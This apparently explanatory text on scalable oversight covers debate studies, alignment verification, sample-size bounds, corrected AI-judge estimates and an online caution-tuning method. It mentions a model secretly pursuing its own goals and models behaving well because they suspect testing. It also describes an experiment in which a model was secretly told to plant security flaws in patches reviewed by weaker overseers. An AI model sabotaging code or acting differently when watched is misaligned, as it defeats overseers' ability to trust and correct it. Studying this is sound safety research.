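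Some questions may have no reliable answer to measure against. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. The hardest are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In the paper's example, AI agents do safety research on their own successors. Breaking down the question of whether the next model secretly pursues its own goals leads to the smaller question of how relevant an experiment on a different model is, and experts may also disagree about that.

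Bowkis and colleagues still think breaking a task down is useful if people judge each part correctly more often than they would judge the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research. For a deletion rule, people can probably judge "did the user name this file?" more reliably than the whole, but this may not be true of "would the user have minded?"

Correct small answers can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers support the safety of a new model, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine pieces of evidence that share uncertainty. Majority voting over papers has this weakness because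 the debaters argue about individual papers and accept the voting rule without debate.

### Two studies of people checking AI answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people evaluate an AI that they know is usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a first answer, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot answered exactly three of the four correctly.

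People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the chatbot's 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This half reached 73% and the other half 69%, but the difference was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did help on questions the chatbot got wrong.

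Each participant faced one question on which the chatbot's answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly anyway. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it further. Recchia and colleagues warn that this wouldn't work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

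The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written.

| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer and research | Half of 106 | 74% |
| AI answer, research and AI-written guidelines | Half of 106 | 73% |
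| Research only | 10 | 73% |

After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers did no better than if they had trusted the model. Their confidence in its answers rose during the research even when those answers were wrong, including in the second wave of participants, who could earn a $15 bonus per correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for any part of a wrong answer became more confident in all of it. But both randomized groups saw the AI's answer, so some of the rise may come from questions that would mislead anyone. Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 others, but the group is too small to support strong conclusions.

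This is weaker evidence against debate than it may seem, because the participants had to evaluate entire answers with no opponent to point them to the step most likely to be wrong. The guidelines were also poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert. The studies do show what happens when a judge already knows which answer a usually reliable AI prefers, as a judge in a real debate often would.

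The choice of comparison also affects how good debate looks. Several earlier experiments found that judges do better with debate than with a single AI adviser, but the adviser in those experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues let the adviser argue for the answer it chose, which makes it a harder baseline for debate to beat.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on human judges who already held mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. They were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser argued against their beliefs. Debate also reduced overconfidence among the skeptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise found that debate helps people correct themselves,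 but found no such benefit when weaker AI models were the judges.

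## Checking the result with human and AI labels

Checking that a trained agent obeys a constraint can take fewer questions than learning the constraint did. A learner needed seven questions to find a speed cap to within 1%. A tester who knows the cap, and knows that the agent follows some cap, needs only two questions, as a teacher needed two examples.

Checking a trained agent can also take far more feedback than identifying the rule it should follow. Twenty well-chosen questions are enough to identify the deletion rule with twenty possible conditions. But if the tester knows nothing about how the agent chooses, it takes about 30,000 checks to show that the agent breaks the rule in fewer than one case in 10,000. The number of checks needed depends on how much the agent's behavior in one case reveals about its behavior in others.

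### A short test for a rational agent

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) design a kind of driver's test for whether an agent is aligned. They assume that the agent maximizes a weighted sum of features and that the tester uses the same features and knows her own weights. They call the agent aligned if every policy that is optimal under its weights is also optimal under hers.

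In each state s, the tester compares her best action a with each worse action b. Let Φ(s, a) be the discounted feature totals from taking action a and then following her optimal policy. An agent with weights w′ is aligned if, for all these pairs,

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

Each inequality keeps the weights on one side of a flat surface through zero, and the weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone. The test needs only the inequalities that form the sides of the cone. The inequalities are strict to rule out an agent with all its weights at zero, which would be indifferent between all policies and might do anything.

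In the deletion task from the first section, asking first earned 0.72 on average and deleting at once earned 1. Suppose an agent gains w from each deletion and loses c if it deletes without permission, and the task ends if the user says no. The agent will ask first if w > 0 and 0.72w > w − c, or equivalently c > 0.28w. Two questions are enough to test these conditions: does the agent prefer asking to doing nothing, and does it prefer asking to deleting at once?

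An agent with w = 1 and c = 0.3 passes, even if the user would set c at 5. Checking is easier than learning here because the tester doesn't have to find c. But the result holds only for this environment. If the agent works with users who say yes half the time, asking is worth 0.45 to it and deleting at once is still worth 0.7, so it will stop asking.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can check an agent across infinitely many environments with the same states and rewards. The tester has to build two special environments, and each query reveals what the agent would do in every state. Suppose we rescale the tester's rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1. In each of the other states, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble between the best state and the worst.

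If a state is worth 0.70, the gamble offers a 69% chance of the best state in the first environment and a 71% chance in the second. An aligned agent stays put in the first environment and gambles in the second. An agent that chooses this way in every state must value each one within 0.01 of the tester's value, on the same scale. With γ = 0.9, it then loses at most 0.2 in total discounted reward in any of the environments. The number of queries needed to learn the agent's reward this way would grow with the logarithm of the number of states.

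The two queries are large, though, revealing 1,996 choices when there are 1,000 states. The proof also divides by the range of the agent's rewards, so it doesn't cover an agent that values every state equally, which could pass by luck.

A tester who can't write down her weights can answer comparisons instead, and a program can turn her answers into a test. In a driving simulator with a simulated tester, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and using more than 50 comparisons added little. One perfect test kept only six of the 100 questions the tester had answered. Each new agent answers those six questions, so testing it takes no further human labels. In a pilot with real human preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

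All of this assumes the agent is rational. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment if the tester can only watch what the agent does. For example, an agent that fails to ask 1% of the time has a 37% chance of asking in every one of 100 observations.

### Three divided by the tolerated rate

Without assumptions about how the agent chooses, the tester can still take a random sample of its runs and count violations. If violations occur in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent checks is at most e^(−pn), as in the bound for direct labels. This falls to 5% when

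n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

If 300 checks find no violations, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%. For the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 checks must find none. At ten seconds each, 30,000 checks take 83 hours. If each check took 109 minutes, as a GDPval review does, they would take 27 years of full-time work.

An agent has to be much better than the required rate to pass reliably. One that breaks the rule once in 100,000 cases is ten times safer than required, but it still has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 30,000 checks. A tester who wants to allow one violation has to decide so before testing begins and needs about 47,400 checks. If the developer retrains the agent after a failure, the tester has to restart the count with new cases.

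The checks also have to be accurate. If reviewers miss 20% of violations at random, the tester needs about 37,400 clean checks instead of 30,000. If they wrongly flag one permitted act in 1,000, they will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 checks, and someone has to examine each one.

As with direct labels, the guarantee covers only cases like those in the sample. Suppose the agent breaks the rule only in shared folders, which make up 0.1% of the test cases and 10% of the cases in its next job. A bound of 1 violation per 10,000 cases in the test then becomes a bound of 1 per 100 in the next job. If the test includes no shared folders, it gives no bound for them. Current models also often suspect they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

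### A small average error can lead to a large loss

Training changes which cases occur, so a learned reward can look accurate before training and still lead to terrible behavior. Suppose the original agent asks before deleting in 999 runs out of 1,000 and deletes the backups in the other one. The true reward is 1 for asking and −10 for deleting the backups. The learned reward is also 1 for asking, but it is +5 for deleting the backups.

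The learned reward is wrong by 15 in one run out of 1,000, so its average error is 0.015. But an agent that maximizes it will delete the backups every time and lose 11 per run compared with asking. In general, if training makes a kind of case C times as common, the average error can grow by a factor of up to C, which is 1,000 here.

Penalizing departures from the original agent helps only if the penalty is strong enough. With the kind of penalty described earlier, the trained agent would delete the backups in 5% of runs at a strength of 1 and in 75% at a strength of 0.5.

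Labeling more of the original agent's runs would reveal the problem slowly, because only one run in 1,000 involves the backups. A tester who checks the fully optimized agent would find it in the first run, so the clean sample has to come from that agent.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

An AI judge can label far more runs than people can, but it may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small human sample to measure the bias and subtract it. If the AI labels N runs, and both the AI and people label another n runs from the same source, the estimated violation rate is

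average AI label on the N runs − average of (AI label − human label) on the n runs

The second average estimates the average error in the AI's labels, so the result is unbiased however inaccurate the AI is. The result's variance is the variance of (AI − human) divided by n, plus the variance of the AI labels divided by N. When N is large, most of the uncertainty comes from disagreements between the AI and people.

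Suppose an AI judge flags 8.4% of 10,000 runs. In another 500 runs, the judge flags 40 and people flag 50, with 35 flagged by both. The judge's rate is 2 points too low on those 500 runs, so the corrected estimate is 10.4%. The 95% margin of error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.6 from the 500 human labels alone. Getting the same margin without the AI would take about 1,040 human labels.

This treats the human labels as the truth, so the corrected estimate misses any violation that leaves no trace in the log people read.

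The usual margin of error is also unreliable when violations are rare. If the AI and people agree on all 500 shared runs, the formula gives zero uncertainty for the correction, but by the 3/n rule the AI could still be wrong 0.6% of the time. So even if an AI judge clears a million runs, people have to check about 30,000 of them to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 is a violation.

### Why an AI judge may save only half the labels

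The possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the AI and human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

however many AI labels it uses. The proof assumes yes-or-no labels and a random human sample. In the example above, ρ² is 0.58, so the 500 labels could be worth at most about 1,190.

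They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but wrong at least as often as the agent it evaluates. In that case, the AI labels can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose an agent breaks the rule in 1% of runs and the judge mislabels 1% of runs. A judge that never flags anything has this error rate and agrees with people 99% of the time, but it is useless. The most useful judge with the same error rate catches every violation and raises one false alarm per violation. Half its flags are then false, and ρ² is 0.495.

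Better AI removes this limit only if judges improve faster than the agents they check, because the same judge saves fewer human labels as the agent gets safer. For example, a judge that catches every violation but also flags 1% of all runs by mistake can save 90% of the human labels when the agent breaks the rule in 10% of runs. The saving falls to about 49% when the agent breaks it in 1% of runs, and to 1% when the agent breaks it in 0.01%.

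A larger reduction in human labels is possible when judging is easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor of 2 rises to 2/k if the judge makes k times as many mistakes as the agent, with k below 1. A deletion rule may allow this, because checking a log to see whether the agent had permission can be easier than tidying a folder well.

Skipping the correction can produce badly wrong rankings. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Two newer models get all of those right and some of the rest, scoring 85% and 95%. The weaker model shares more of the judge's mistakes, so it agrees with the judge on 95% of questions, while the stronger one agrees on only 85%. An evaluation that treats the judge's answers as correct will therefore rank the weaker model higher.

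Dorner and colleagues calculated how much an AI judge could reduce the number of human labels needed on a test of general knowledge and a chatbot benchmark. With yes-or-no labels, the reduction was less than twofold, and often far less, except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge report probabilities helped a little.

### Choosing which cases people label

Later work has clarified how to get the most from a fixed number of human labels, but it hasn't overturned this limit. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares pairs of translation systems. The share of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences. The 95% intervals from one AI judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of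 the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends using judges with a squared correlation (ρ²) of at least 0.4, which makes each human label as informative as about 1.5 labels without a judge.

The proof by Dorner and colleagues assumes that people label a random sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) instead proposes having people label the cases where the AI is least reliable. This can save many more human labels, but only if the designer knows which cases those are.

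Suppose a judge flags 2% of runs as violations, half of them correctly, and people can label 1,000 runs to estimate the violation rate. The designer assigns 900 labels to flagged runs and 100 to the rest. If the judge misses no violations, the estimate's expected squared error is 89 times smaller than with a random sample of 1,000 runs. If 1% of the unflagged runs are violations, the expected squared error is about five times larger than with a random sample, because 100 labels have to represent 98% of the runs.

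Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found both effects in real data. As a simpler procedure, they recommend sorting the cases into groups by AI score, having people label the same share of each group, and combining the human averages. In their main tests with ten score groups, the best fixed correction of the kind they studied reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because sorting had already captured most of the benefit of the scores.

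Adding AI judges brings diminishing returns. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared 32 models with people on three language tasks that had many human answers per question. Together, the models estimated the spread of human answers about as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. Li, Yu and Li extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth at most four people, because the models share many of their errors.

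Designers sometimes try to remove a known bias from the judge, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that removing the preference for length made a judge worse at finding the best summaries in one machine-written set. People also gave longer summaries in that set higher scores, with a correlation of 0.79. Without human labels, a designer can't tell whether such a preference is a bias or part of the standard.

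Human labels are still needed after the judge seems good. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that reliable ranking requires continued sampling of human feedback when human preferences are noisy.

A designer can also write down the rule and have an AI use it to label cases. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) cites Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, as evidence that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgment. The designer still needs human labels to check how the AI applies the rule. If she fixes the wording first, 300 human labels that all agree with the AI's are again enough for a 1% limit. If she tries 20 wordings on the same labels and keeps one that fits them all, the earlier bound for a finite set of rules requires about 600.

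### Adjusting an agent's caution during use

A test before release can't cover conditions that arise only later. Overman and Bayati therefore adjust the agent's caution while it works. At each step, the agent gives every candidate action a score U(a), and several weaker AI overseers score the actions too. One candidate is a fallback a₀, such as doing nothing, which must never cause a violation. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

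U(a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where qᵢ(a) is the score from overseer i. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious, because it penalizes actions that the overseers rate differently from the fallback. After each step, the system learns whether a violation occurred (ℓ = 1) or not (ℓ = 0) and updates λ:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 clean steps cancel one violation.

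The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Let λ̄ be a level at which the agent always chooses the fallback. No violation can occur at or above λ̄, so λ never exceeds λ̄ + η if it starts below that. If λ starts at λ₀, the violation rate over T steps is therefore at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

With λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 1, the bound in the example is 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000. Unlike the clean-sample rule, the bound holds for any sequence of cases, even one an adversary chooses.

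The method needs a correct verdict after every step, but Overman and Bayati show that delays and random errors in the verdicts weaken the bound only moderately. Undetected violations are worse. If 40% of violations go undetected, the system could hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate was 8.3%. The overseers also have to score every other action differently from the fallback, because no value of λ can discourage an action that they all score the same as the fallback.

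The method also becomes less strict whenever nothing goes wrong. In its basic form, λ can even fall below zero, which makes the agent favor actions that the overseers rate differently from the fallback. Overman and Bayati prevented this in their coding experiment by keeping λ at zero or above, and the bound still holds with this change. They acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it responds only after a violation.

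In the coding experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the thorough patch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed each patch ten times. Always choosing the minimal patch solved 12% of the issues, and none of the chosen patches had planted flaws. Always choosing the thorough patch solved 29%, but 55% of the chosen patches had planted flaws.

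The last column of the table shows how many issues a weighted coin flip between the minimal and thorough patches would solve with the same share of flawed patches. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

| Target rate α | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
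| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

The method's control of λ kept the rate of flawed patches close to the target, but the overseers' scores added little information about which patches were safe. At a target of 5%, the method solved only about two more issues out of 300 than the coin flip would have.

The results were better in a text-based game with ethical choices, where an AI model also judged violations. With a target of 15%, the constrained agent had a violation rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an unconstrained agent, and earned about the same reward. With a target of 5%, its rate was 6.2% after 100 steps, slightly above the target but well within what the bound allows for such a short run.
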